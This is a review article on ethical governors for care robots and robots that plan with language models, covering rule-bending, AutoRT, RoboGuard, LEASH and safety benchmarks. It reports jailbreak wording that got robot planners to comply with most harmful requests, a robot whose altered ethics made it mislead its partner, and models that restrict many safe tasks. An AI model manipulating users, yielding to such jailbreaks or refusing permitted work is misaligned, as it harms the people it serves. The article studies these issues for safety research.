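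### Bending a rule at the bathroom door

Some rules exist to protect a person's choices, and a governor may have to decide when to break them. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2023) presents a simulated governor that can make this decision. Pro-social rule bending means deliberately breaking a rule to make someone better off.

Their robot follows an elderly resident who lives alone, and records daily activities so that others can spot cognitive problems. The resident goes into the bathroom and orders the robot not to follow. Bathroom visits average 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, but this time the resident does not come out. The robot can wait outside, go in, or leave to charge its battery.

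The governor scores each option on autonomy, wellbeing and availability. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1 and disobeying one scores −0.7. Waiting scores lower on wellbeing the longer the robot has gone without seeing the resident, and the score drops below zero after 15 minutes, one standard deviation above the average. Availability depends on the battery. The governor also looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions. It bends a rule only if the experts would approve and the action fits the robot's "character", a set of priorities rated from 1 to 10, which here were 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability.

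Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that always followed its rules and one that added up the scores.

| Situation | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Resident never comes out | Never goes in | Goes in after a long wait | Goes in after about 15 minutes |
| Resident comes out unharmed after 20 minutes | Waits | Waits | Goes in for no benefit |
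| Battery almost empty | Does not check on the resident | Leaves as soon as it needs charging | Stays as long as it can, charges, then checks |
| Resident has been injured there before | Waits | Goes in sooner than usual, but still late | Goes in sooner |

The robot cannot distinguish the second situation from the third until the resident comes out, so a robot that helps promptly in one will intrude in the other. If the lengths of visits follow a normal distribution, about 16% last longer than 15 minutes, so a robot that entered after 15 minutes would come in almost daily on a resident who used the bathroom five times a day. Waiting 20 minutes would reduce this to about once every nine days, but someone who had fallen would wait five minutes longer for help.

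The dilemma is this hard partly because the robot has only three options. A human carer would knock and ask if everything was all right, which respects the order and also checks on the resident. If the robot could do the same, it could keep waiting when the resident answered. Silence would be a much better reason to go in than the amount of time that had passed.

### A robot with an adjustable character

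*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) presents a later version and focuses on the character settings. Virtue ethicists judge conduct by a person's character and hold that people learn to act well by observing good examples. The robot's settings represent character, and its store of expert opinions represents the good examples.

This robot reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident agrees but doesn't take it. The robot can report this to a care worker, record it and wait for the next dose, or remind the resident again. Its rules require a report.

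Write C for the robot's setting for a value, up to 10. If the experts approve of an action that breaks a rule, the governor allows it only if all of these hold:

- The action scores at least (10 − C)/10 on the value the experts wanted to promote.
- It scores no lower than −(10 − C)/10 on the other value.
- Its risk is within a limit that rises with the robot's risk setting.

Recording the missed dose without reporting it scores 0.5 for autonomy. A robot with an autonomy setting of 5 needs a score of at least 0.5, so it is allowed to do this if the action passes the other tests. A robot with a setting of 4 needs at least 0.6, so it is not.

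Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters with medicines of low, medium and high importance, and with either zero or two previously missed doses. The table shows some of the results.

| Character | Painkiller, none missed before | Painkiller, two missed before | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Records it after two more reminders | Records it after one more reminder | Reports at once |
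| Moderate on everything | Records it after two more reminders | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds again, then reports | Reports at once | Reports at once |

A robot's character made a difference when the stakes were low. When the missed dose was insulin, the experts agreed with the rule and every robot reported it immediately. This prevents an extreme setting from causing a death, but it also stops residents from refusing insulin privately, whatever the setting.

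Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5. The only one of their 48 ratings below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept reminding the resident about a painkiller. But the ethicists were told to consider the robot's character, rules and expert opinions, so a high rating may mean only that a robot acted in character. One ethicist expected the two robots that favoured autonomy to overrule the experts, and so gave them lower marks when they reported a missed blood pressure pill.

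### From helpful to hostile

A governor that can predict what a person wants and what will influence them can use those predictions against that person. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* demonstrates this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. A humanoid robot stood in for the player and walked to one of two buttons, only one of which won. A second robot, the assistant, could identify the winning button. The helpful version of the assistant pointed to it if the player was heading for the other one, and otherwise did nothing.

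Vanderelst and Winfield then made very small changes to how the ethical layer valued outcomes. One change made the assistant competitive, so it went to the winning button itself and sometimes blocked the player's way. Another made it aggressive, so it directed the player to the losing button even though it gained nothing by doing so. All three versions had the same abilities to predict and to influence. The stand-in for the player always followed the assistant's advice. A real player would probably stop trusting it after a few losses, but a confused resident who relies on a robot every day might not notice the change.

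Vanderelst and Winfield considered several safeguards. Ethical standards and the fear of exposure might restrain manufacturers. They recommended having no adjustable ethics settings, so that users and technicians could not choose harmful ones. A manufacturer could protect the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot verify them with a secure server, and the robot would run without explicit ethics if the check failed. They expected determined attackers to get around both measures, for instance by stealing the keys, and concluded that engineering would not be enough without regulation.

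The server check could also create a new weakness. Running without a governor is a reasonable fallback for a robot that is safe without one, but not for a robot that relies on its governor to detect that somebody has collapsed. An attacker who could make the check fail would remove that protection without changing any rules.

### Who may change the settings

The advice to lock the settings conflicts with the purpose of making a robot's character adjustable. Ramanayake and Nallur argue that ethical expectations vary between places, so one fixed robot cannot suit them all. If nobody can adjust the robot, the manufacturer decides how much a resident's wishes count.

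In their design, whoever has authority to set up the robot chooses its character, and one care home might choose differently from another. The decision is made closer to the resident, but not necessarily by the resident. A care home also has its own reasons to prefer caution, since it may be blamed for an accident.

A compromise would be to let residents adjust the settings within fixed limits. A scale from 1 to 10 can make a robot more or less protective. Unlike the change in the shell game, it cannot make the robot value harm, although somebody with access to the code still could. Residents would also need to be able to use the controls. *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot* reports a survey of 475 nursing students. Their agreement that older people should choose some of a robot's functions and disable others averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale,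 but their agreement that older people can manage a robot averaged only 1.9.

### Protection and self-determination

The European care-robot project ACCOMPANY proposed making autonomy the "overriding and organising value" when values conflict, arguing that public policy aims to let older people run their lives as other adults do for as long as possible. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, presented such conflicts to focus groups of older people and carers in several countries. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, report that the participants agreed with putting autonomy first except when safety was at risk. This is a large exception because safety is the usual reason for overriding someone.

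Supporters of letting robots override people can argue that a fall or a missed insulin dose may do permanent damage, and that a person with dementia may not understand the risk. Opponents can reply that a robot's prediction may be wrong, and that small intrusions add up. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes a 2012 warning by Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey that restraining people to prevent harm could lead to "authoritarian robotics".

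Much of the disagreement depends on whether the person can make the decision. Overriding a resident who understands the risk of skipping a pill is hard to justify, but leaving alone a resident who has forgotten what the pill is for may be neglect. None of the governors built for these studies is designed to distinguish the two cases. People also find this difficult. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, a study without robots, found that older people and relatives disagreed about who should have support in refusing medicine. It also confirmed that some staff respond to a refusal by giving the medicine covertly.

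Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed residents, staff and relatives at a nursing home about a robot that would take residents to therapy. Only 5 of the 23 participants were residents. The groups agreed that the robot should respect a resident's refusal, but carers and therapists wanted it to notify them so that they could intervene. Ramanayake and Nallur's governor gives notifying staff in this way the same autonomy score as disobeying the resident. Zhong and Schmiedel raised a similar concern, that residents might feel staff were watching them through the robot. The groups agreed less about letting residents walk back alone, which carers considered unsafe for people with poor mobility or judgement.

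Other recent studies suggest that people want to control when a robot acts as well as what it does. In *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025), participants insisted that the user always have the final say. One, aged 69, wanted the robot to stop immediately when told to, then ask whether to change the plan or give up. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture, wanted the furniture to ask before moving or closing a drawer. They welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or with routines such as taking medicine, but otherwise preferred to ask for it. Both studies recorded what people said they would want, but did not test how people react when a robot overrules them.

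Sometimes a better option makes overriding the person unnecessary. Zhong and Schmiedel describe research by Kim and colleagues on a robot that uses a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. When a resident asked it to stop filming, medical staff thought it should obey at once, whereas carers thought they needed to keep watching. Their answers led to a design that analyses the movement of the person's joints without storing the camera footage.

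## Governors for robots that plan with language models, 2023 to 2026

Since about 2022, roboticists have used large language models as planners. A person gives the robot an instruction in plain language, and the model works out the steps. In Principles2Plan, a language model drafted ethical rules for an ordinary planner. In most of the systems below, a language model proposes the actions itself, and a second model often checks them.

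### Why the governor usually gets one plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical planner, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the instruction, a map written as text and a list of functions it can call. The map lists regions, the paths between them and the objects the robot can reach from each region. The functions include going to a region, exploring it, inspecting an object and asking the user to clarify. If a user asks whether a door is closed, the model might write three calls: go to the region by the door, inspect the door, and answer.

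A language model writes its plan one piece of text at a time, basing each piece on the text before it, so a single run produces one plan, usually one of the more likely ones. A symbolic planner keeps many partial plans in memory and can return to them when the first one fails, but a language model has no such list. Newer models can compare alternatives in their reasoning before they answer, but the governor typically receives only the answer. Designers can ask for several plans, but each one takes more computing, and plans from the same model may be minor variations on one idea. The set P of proposed plans therefore often has one member, as it did for Arkin's governor.

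Checking is also slow if a general-purpose model does it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna as a checker. Each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more checks. A person walking at 1.3 m/s covers 26 metres in 20 seconds.

### A constitution for office robots

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, introduced a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English that designers put in the model's prompt. Google DeepMind used it over seven months in four office buildings, where 53 robots made 77,000 attempts at everyday tasks to collect training data. Each attempt went as follows:

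1. One model described the scene from the robot's camera and listed objects in it.
2. A language model proposed up to ten tasks, with the constitution in its prompt.
3. A second prompt, also containing the constitution, went through the tasks. It either assigned each one to a method, such as remote control by a person, or rejected it with a reason.
4. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

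The constitution begins with Asimov's laws, changed in two ways. The first law no longer forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little. The robot's own safety comes before obedience, because people might ask for tasks that would damage it. Other rules exclude sharp objects, electrical equipment, anything heavier than a book, and any task involving people or animals. A robot under this constitution would have no duty to intercept the person in the opening case, and the rule against tasks involving people might even forbid it.

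In a sample of 64 scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks, and the researchers judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of the 31, and the robots' operators had to turn down the other 14. The filter also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its 45 rejections were unnecessary.

The team then set up five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, such as sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They tried each prompt with and without the constitution.

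| Prompt that proposes tasks | Safe tasks proposed | Safe after a filter without the constitution | Safe after a filter with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constitution | 9 of 50 | 5 of 34 | 8 of 14 |
| With the constitution | 35 of 50 | 26 of 39 | 25 of 30 |

The filter with the constitution raised the share of safe tasks in both rows, but it could only remove tasks. The robot had 8 safe tasks to choose from when the planner's prompt had no rules, and 25 when both prompts had them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, a 2026 paper, argues that designers must build safety into such robots from the beginning instead of adding it later. These results support that argument for the planner's prompt, but the numbers are small, and 5 of the 30 tasks left when both prompts had rules were still unsafe.

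After a rejection, an AutoRT robot picks another task from its list. This works because almost any harmless task produces useful data, but a robot sent to fetch someone's medicine cannot do an unrelated task instead.

Handwritten rules also leave out many household dangers. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models draft the rules from hospital injury reports and pictures of ordinary rooms with hazards added. With the best generated constitution, a model's verdicts matched people's 84.3% of the time. Automatically amending the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

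Their check can also return a correction. When a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the model reported a violation, explained the fire hazard and suggested turning off the stove first. This gives the robot an option that was not in the original instruction. However, the 84.3% measures only agreement about which instructions are undesirable, not the quality of the suggested corrections.

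### From general rules to formulas

Ravichandran and colleagues' governor, RoboGuard, starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm people, and avoid hazardous areas. A second GPT-4o model receives these rules, the robot's functions and the current map. It never receives the user's messages, so a user cannot argue it out of the rules. It reasons through each rule and writes restrictions for the scene in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example,

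G(!goto(lab))

means "always, do not go to the lab". A rule against blocking a doorway can become G(goto(door) → F(!goto(door))), where F means "eventually", so a robot that goes to the doorway must later leave it.

RoboGuard's restrictions change with the robot's map. In one trial on a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a restriction that prevented it from driving into them.

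An ordinary program, with no language model, then turns the restrictions, which are written as formulas, into a finite-state machine and runs the plan through it step by step. It never approves a plan that breaks the formulas, but the formulas can be wrong. Some failures occurred because the model had not identified a hammer as a possible weapon.

RoboGuard's published algorithm returns the plan if it passes and the safety formula if it doesn't. This is less than Ravichandran and colleagues describe, which is a plan that follows the original as closely as safety allows. Suppose a robot has to get from the hall to the kitchen and plans to stop in a lab where there has been a chemical spill. RoboGuard would reject the plan and return "never go to the lab". The robot could satisfy that formula by taking the corridor to the kitchen, but it could also satisfy it by staying in the hall and never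 reaching the kitchen.

Something still has to search the map for the corridor route, which is easy on a small map. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe many methods for finding plans that satisfy such formulas in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. They also stress the tension between modelling the world accurately and keeping the computation manageable.

The formulas have another gap, because they refer to function calls. The robot's "go to" function computes the shortest path itself, so a plan that named only the kitchen could pass the check and still take the robot through the lab. To prevent this, the restriction would also have to apply to the paths the function computes.

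The tests used 70 harmful requests in each of three simulated environments. GPT-4o refused nearly 99% of them when they were worded plainly. When the researchers used wording designed to defeat those refusals, the robot's planner complied with 92.3% of the requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. RoboGuard also blocked all 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, and it allowed every safe task both in simulation and on the real robot.

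Each check took one query to the model and about 4,330 tokens (words or parts of words). Much of the benefit came from letting the model reason before it wrote the formulas. In one set of tests, removing that step raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4.3% to 12.8%.

These results measure how well RoboGuard blocks plans. They don't show how often the robot can still finish a useful task after RoboGuard rejects its first plan. The safe tasks were errands such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, where the first plan was probably already harmless.

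### Setting limits before the planner chooses

RoboGuard checks a plan that the model has already written. GRACE, a design from January 2026, tells the planner beforehand what is permissible. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide the work among four parts:

- The moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, such as "protect private data" or "report a danger".
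- The decision module, which can contain a language model, picks a specific action of a permitted kind, such as calling a particular number.
- The guard checks that the specific action really is of a permitted kind, and blocks it otherwise.
- The moral adviser, who may be a person or a committee, points out bad decisions and explains what the system should have done and why.

The moral module stores its reasons as rules of the form "if X is true, that is a reason to do Y", and it can rank one rule above another. When two rules conflict, the module follows the higher-ranked one. If they are unranked, it permits both actions.

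The worked example is an imaginary therapy chatbot, though the design is also meant for robots. The chatbot starts with two rules, which are to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private and they have not expressed a wish, so only the first rule applies. The decision module chooses to do nothing, and the guard approves because this reveals no private data. The adviser then objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this duty as a third rule and ranks it above privacy.

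In the second scenario, a patient sends the same message and asks the chatbot not to intervene. Reporting now takes priority over privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against the patient's wishes, so the chatbot may either report or do as the patient asks. The decision module chooses to report. Before the call goes out, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

The reasons in the example are easy to inspect and correct, but the correction comes only after a patient has gone without help. Designers could reduce this risk by running the adviser through invented cases before deployment. The second scenario is also uncomfortable because it leaves the hardest choice to the decision module, whose job is to pursue the system's goals effectively.

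The first failure occurred partly because the decision module did not search for better options. Once the rules had excluded reporting, it defaulted to doing nothing, although the feasible set F contained better permissible actions. The chatbot could have urged the patient to keep talking or given them the number of a crisis line. Both actions satisfied the privacy rule because neither revealed the patient's location.

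After the guard rejects an action, it can request another from the decision module or propose an alternative itself. The moral module can also pass on its reasons to inform the second attempt. Jahn and colleagues report early implementations for a language model and for an agent that learns by trial and error, but a full evaluation is still to come.

### A risk score and a safe pose

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, present a simpler governor for robot arms. A small language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability p that it is ethically unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

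R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − max(p, 1 − p)) + 0.2V.

The second term measures the model's uncertainty, and V is the variance of its two probabilities, p and 1 − p. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, the governor's only response is to move the arm to a preset safe pose.

With two classes, every term in the formula depends only on p, so the formula does not combine three separate kinds of evidence. The table uses V = 2(p − ½)², the version of the variance that fits the published range of scores.

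| p | First term | Uncertainty term | Variance term | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.496 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.624 |

R always rises with p, so any threshold on R is equivalent to a threshold on p. For example, a threshold of 0.4 blocks exactly the tasks that the model rates as at least 50% likely to be unsafe. The last two terms also counteract each other, since uncertainty is greatest when p is 0.5 and the variance is greatest when p is 0 or 1.

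In the published counts, the model classified 2,039 of 2,782 cases correctly (73%). It passed 419 of the 1,285 ethically sensitive cases (33%) and flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). An arm that followed these verdicts would carry out about a third of the tasks it should refuse and retreat to its safe pose for more than a fifth of the tasks it should do. The model also fitted its training data too closely. Its error on new cases roughly tripled during training, while its error on the training cases fell almost to zero.

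Better training would help, but the governor takes only text as input, so it cannot detect dangers that only a camera would show. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the robot was given the harmless-sounding instruction to put a cup on a coaster, but there was a laptop between them.

*Mechanical Conscience* (May 2026) repairs the proposed action instead of replacing it with a fixed one. Its filter looks for the action u that minimizes

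(u − u₀)² + η × (violation caused by u),

where u₀ is the planner's command and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the command is a speed of 1 and the limit is 0.5. With η = 0.4 the filter reduces the speed only to 0.8, which still breaks the limit. It takes η = 1 or more to bring the speed down to 0.5.

The paper's cumulative score, "mechanical guilt", multiplies the violation at step t by γᵗ, where γ is at most 1, before adding it to the total. If γ is 0.9, a violation at step 20 counts 12% as much as the same violation at the start, which is odd for a record of past behaviour. In a simulation of four agents crossing a shared space, the full method cut near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. This kind of repair suits speeds and positions, which can be changed by small amounts. A formula usually can't adjust a plan written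 in words this way, because the plan involves distinct choices, such as putting a phone in water or leaving it on the table.

### Asking the same model again

LEASH, a system by Zhu and colleagues, repairs plans by returning them to the language model that wrote them. It governs robot arms controlled by models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its three gates use current camera images as well as text. The task gate checks the instruction and can end the task. The action gate checks each step before it runs. During a long movement, the commit gate checks operations such as pouring or opening the gripper.

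If the action gate or the commit gate rejects something, the same planner tries again with new images. The planner starts with the same written safety policy that the gates use. To avoid the 20-second wait, the gates use fast "decision models", which return a safety score instead of text, and the score alone doesn't include a reason.

Without LEASH, six leading models had harm rates ranging from 9.06% to 76.92% across simulation and a physical arm. These rates count near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm. LEASH lowered the rate for all six. The figures below are for GPT-6 Astra in simulation, and the last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

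| Outcome | Without LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 11.23% | 0% |
| Safe success | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| Safe but incomplete | 9.78% | 19.20% |

Harm fell by 11.2 percentage points, but safe successes rose by only 1.8. Most of the net reduction in harm was matched by a rise in incomplete runs, whose share almost doubled. Even the small rise in successes may not come from better plans, because refusing counted as a success in the 29 of 92 simulated tasks where the instruction itself was harmful, and a timely stop counted as one in another 15. Asking again made the robot much safer, but there is little evidence in these figures that it often found another way to do the job.

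They also don't show how often the second proposal differed from the first, and direct evidence on that is scarce. A model that always chooses the likeliest text will tend to repeat itself, like any deterministic planner. Random sampling gives more variety, but retries still help less than the first-attempt success rate suggests. Suppose a model's first plan is permissible 30% of the time. If attempts were independent, four would include a permissible plan 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Now suppose the model can't find a permissible plan in half of all situations and has a 60% chance per attempt in the other half. The first attempt still succeeds 30% of the time, but four attempts succeed only 49% of the time. After one failure, the next attempt has a 17% chance of success.

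Changing the request seems more promising than repeating it. In AutoRT's five difficult scenes, adding the constitution to the first prompt raised the share of safe proposals from 18% to 70%. The test compared separate prompts, not a first and second attempt, but it shows that changing a model's instructions can greatly change what it proposes. So a notice like Arkin's, which names the broken rule, would probably help a language model too.

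### Asking a person

A governor can also look for options outside the model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans and another moves the robot. The company tests whether the planner refuses unsafe function calls and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. A person may know of an option missing from the robot's functions, such as moving the laptop out of the way. But somebody has to be available, and in AutoRT each supervisor already watched three to five robots.

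According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner also halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, can change its route around a hazard while it works. Rerouting is closer to searching for another plan than refusing is.

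Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to every command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. A robot therefore cannot rely on the model to stop it in time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that software below the language model enforce protective stops and limits on force and speed, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone.

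## How governors are tested, 2014 to 2026

LEASH eliminated harm by GPT-6 Astra in simulation but left more tasks unfinished, which a test of harm alone would not have shown. Even a test that measures both doesn't show whether a harmful run happened because the governor chose badly from its list or because the list never included the better action.

As before, h(a) is the harm that action a does, P is the list of proposed actions and F is everything the robot could do. If the robot carries out action c, the harm it could have avoided has two parts:

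choice loss = h(c) − min {h(a) : a in P}

list loss = min {h(a) : a in P} − min {h(a) : a in F}

Suppose a robot does 7 units of harm, the best action on its list would have done 6, and the best action it could have carried out would have done 1. The choice loss is 1 and the list loss is 5. Better rules and predictions could prevent at most 1 unit of harm, and preventing the other 5 would take a better search. If a test reports only the 7, engineers can't tell whether to work on the rules and predictions or on the search.

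### Staged scenes and two-option dilemmas

In the Bristol tests, a second robot stood in for the person. Such tests cover the whole system, including sensors and timing, and they revealed the e-puck's dithering. Researchers who know every option can also tell the two losses apart. The e-puck's list included moves that would have saved somebody, so its failures were choice losses. But researchers can stage only a few scenes in a laboratory, and the same people usually design the hazard, the robot's options and the rules.

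Written dilemmas are much cheaper. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, proposed a shared collection of them as a benchmark and built a searchable prototype. They distinguish three kinds:

- Philosophers' dilemmas expose weaknesses in moral theories. For example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs. Bjørgen and colleagues find these less useful, because nobody expects a robot to compare moral theories.
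- Common-sense dilemmas are easy for people but not for machines, such as whether to bake the user a cake or kill them. They test whether a system can make basic moral distinctions.
- Machine ethics dilemmas arise only for artificial agents. A lorry that takes control from its driver when people are ahead could stop a terrorist from running them over, but robbers could also stop it by standing in the road. A system's answers may reveal its values even if the manufacturer keeps the code secret.

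The proposed format gives each dilemma two actions and describes each action by eight features, such as harm to the owner or loss of privacy. In one example, a car carrying Sarah approaches a narrow tunnel where a child has fallen in the road. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah.

A dilemma with fixed answers tests only how a planner chooses among them, so a planner that found a third option would get no credit for it. A car travelling at 50 km/h that has 10 m left and brakes at 8 m/s² cannot stop, but it would hit the child at about 21 km/h, which the child might well survive. The example cannot represent this outcome, because braking is not one of the actions and each feature is either 0 or 1.

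Bjørgen and colleagues did not score any system, and Dennis still listed benchmarking as an open question in 2021.

### Agreement with ethicists

In 2014, Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, presented GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from cases that ethicists have judged. It compares two actions feature by feature. In an example from Dennis and Fisher, the learned principle might permit a large loss of privacy to avoid a small loss of safety.

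The Andersons checked these principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's answers with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 questions (about 88%). This test gives better evidence about a governor's values than a rescue in an arena does, because almost everyone agrees on what the robot should do in a rescue.

But GenEth ranks only the actions it receives, so agreement doesn't show whether the ethicists would have preferred an action that wasn't offered. A later version chose among six actions for a simulated care robot, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine or notifying an overseer. Testers could look for missing options by letting the ethicists write in other actions.

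### Benchmarks for robots that plan with language models

Language models can answer thousands of test questions without a robot. The ASIMOV benchmark by Sermanet and colleagues has 2,273 test instructions for 310 situations, and 1,140 of the instructions have human labels. A model decides whether each instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Any corrections the model suggests don't affect the score. The best result was 84.3%.

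Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, also tests whether a model can predict the effects of an action. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* Each image was paired with a physical limit, such as the heaviest load a robot can lift. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. The model must identify the most likely injury and its severity, then predict how the action would change the risk.

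GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on questions about the type of injury, but the top models scored only 74% on questions about the effect of the action, which matters more to a governor. Newer models would probably do better. For the videos, models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, about the time a person takes to walk a metre.

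The newest test in the family, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of disguised unsafe requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). The test measures refusal, so it is little evidence of whether a model can find a better action.

Other benchmarks make the model plan. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave planners 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous, and let them use 17 kinds of action. It scored each plan by checking the state of the home afterwards and by having GPT-4 judge whether the plan would work. The most cautious of nine planner designs, all running on GPT-4, refused only 10% of the hazardous requests that spelled out what to do. These results are from an older generation of models.

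A planner can handle a request to break a vase by refusing. Fifty longer tasks are more relevant to the problem of missing options, because their goals are harmless but the plans need a precaution. In one, the planner must cook a potato and then water a plant, turning off the burner within two steps of turning it on. The designs safely completed between 2% and 70% of these tasks.

Yin and colleagues also tried a simple governor, in which GPT-4 checked each step and halted the robot if the step seemed unsafe. It did not make the robots significantly safer without also making them worse at planning.

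Some later benchmarks score the stages of a decision separately. AGENTSAFE, for example, scores perception, planning and execution. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it showed that many robots' models notice a hazard but fail to plan around it. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests judgements about single actions as well as whole household plans, and leaves out errors of perception. In its tests, examples of safe plans consistently helped models finish tasks safely, whereas general safety guidelines helped only proprietary models. Examples supply options as well as rules, so they may have given some models a safe option they lacked, but they could also have improved the models' judgement.

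### The newest results

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. The images were made with a video generator, and most of the single images appear in several tasks with different instructions. For each task, the model chooses whether to go ahead, refuse, ask for missing information, or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences, it can also choose to recover from a failure or call a person. It then explains the risk and proposes a next step.

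An answer counts as complete only if every part that applies is correct. GPT-5 scores the explanation and the next step, and in a trial it agreed with human scorers about 93% of the time. The table gives results for the single-image tasks.

| Model | Right kind of response | Also right about the risk | Complete answer | Went ahead when it should not have | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
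| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.5% | 41.5% | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 21.2% | 14.8% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 96.2% |

Even when Opus 5.5 chose the right kind of response and understood the risk, it proposed an inadequate way to handle that risk 19% of the time. Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra did so 27.1% of the time on image sequences that called for precautions.

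Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to measuring list loss. But each model gives a single answer, which doesn't show whether it considered a better action and rejected it. None of the benchmarks records which alternatives a model considered.

### False alarms

A governor that always stops the robot would get a perfect score for harm on SafeAgentBench, because it would avoid all 450 hazards, but it would fail all 300 safe tasks.

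A planner can also appear safe because it is incompetent. One planner design in that benchmark, CoELA, never refused a detailed hazardous request, yet it had the lowest rate of achieving the harmful goal (16%) because it failed at most things. On the longer tasks, it completed 2% unsafely and 2% safely, while another design, KARMA, completed 11% unsafely and 70% safely.

The last column of the table above shows false alarms in current models. Opus 5.5 restricted almost half of the tasks it could safely have carried out. That figure counts needless questions, which inconvenience the user less than a refusal. The rate may also be lower in ordinary homes, where fewer hazards are in view. Safety training can make false alarms more common. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples. When then tested on image sequences, neither model went ahead when it should have refused,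 taken precautions or asked for help, but both restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks.

False alarms matter more on a working robot than in a benchmark full of hazards. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is dangerous and a governor wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. The governor would raise about 50 false alarms for every real danger, and its owner may switch it off.

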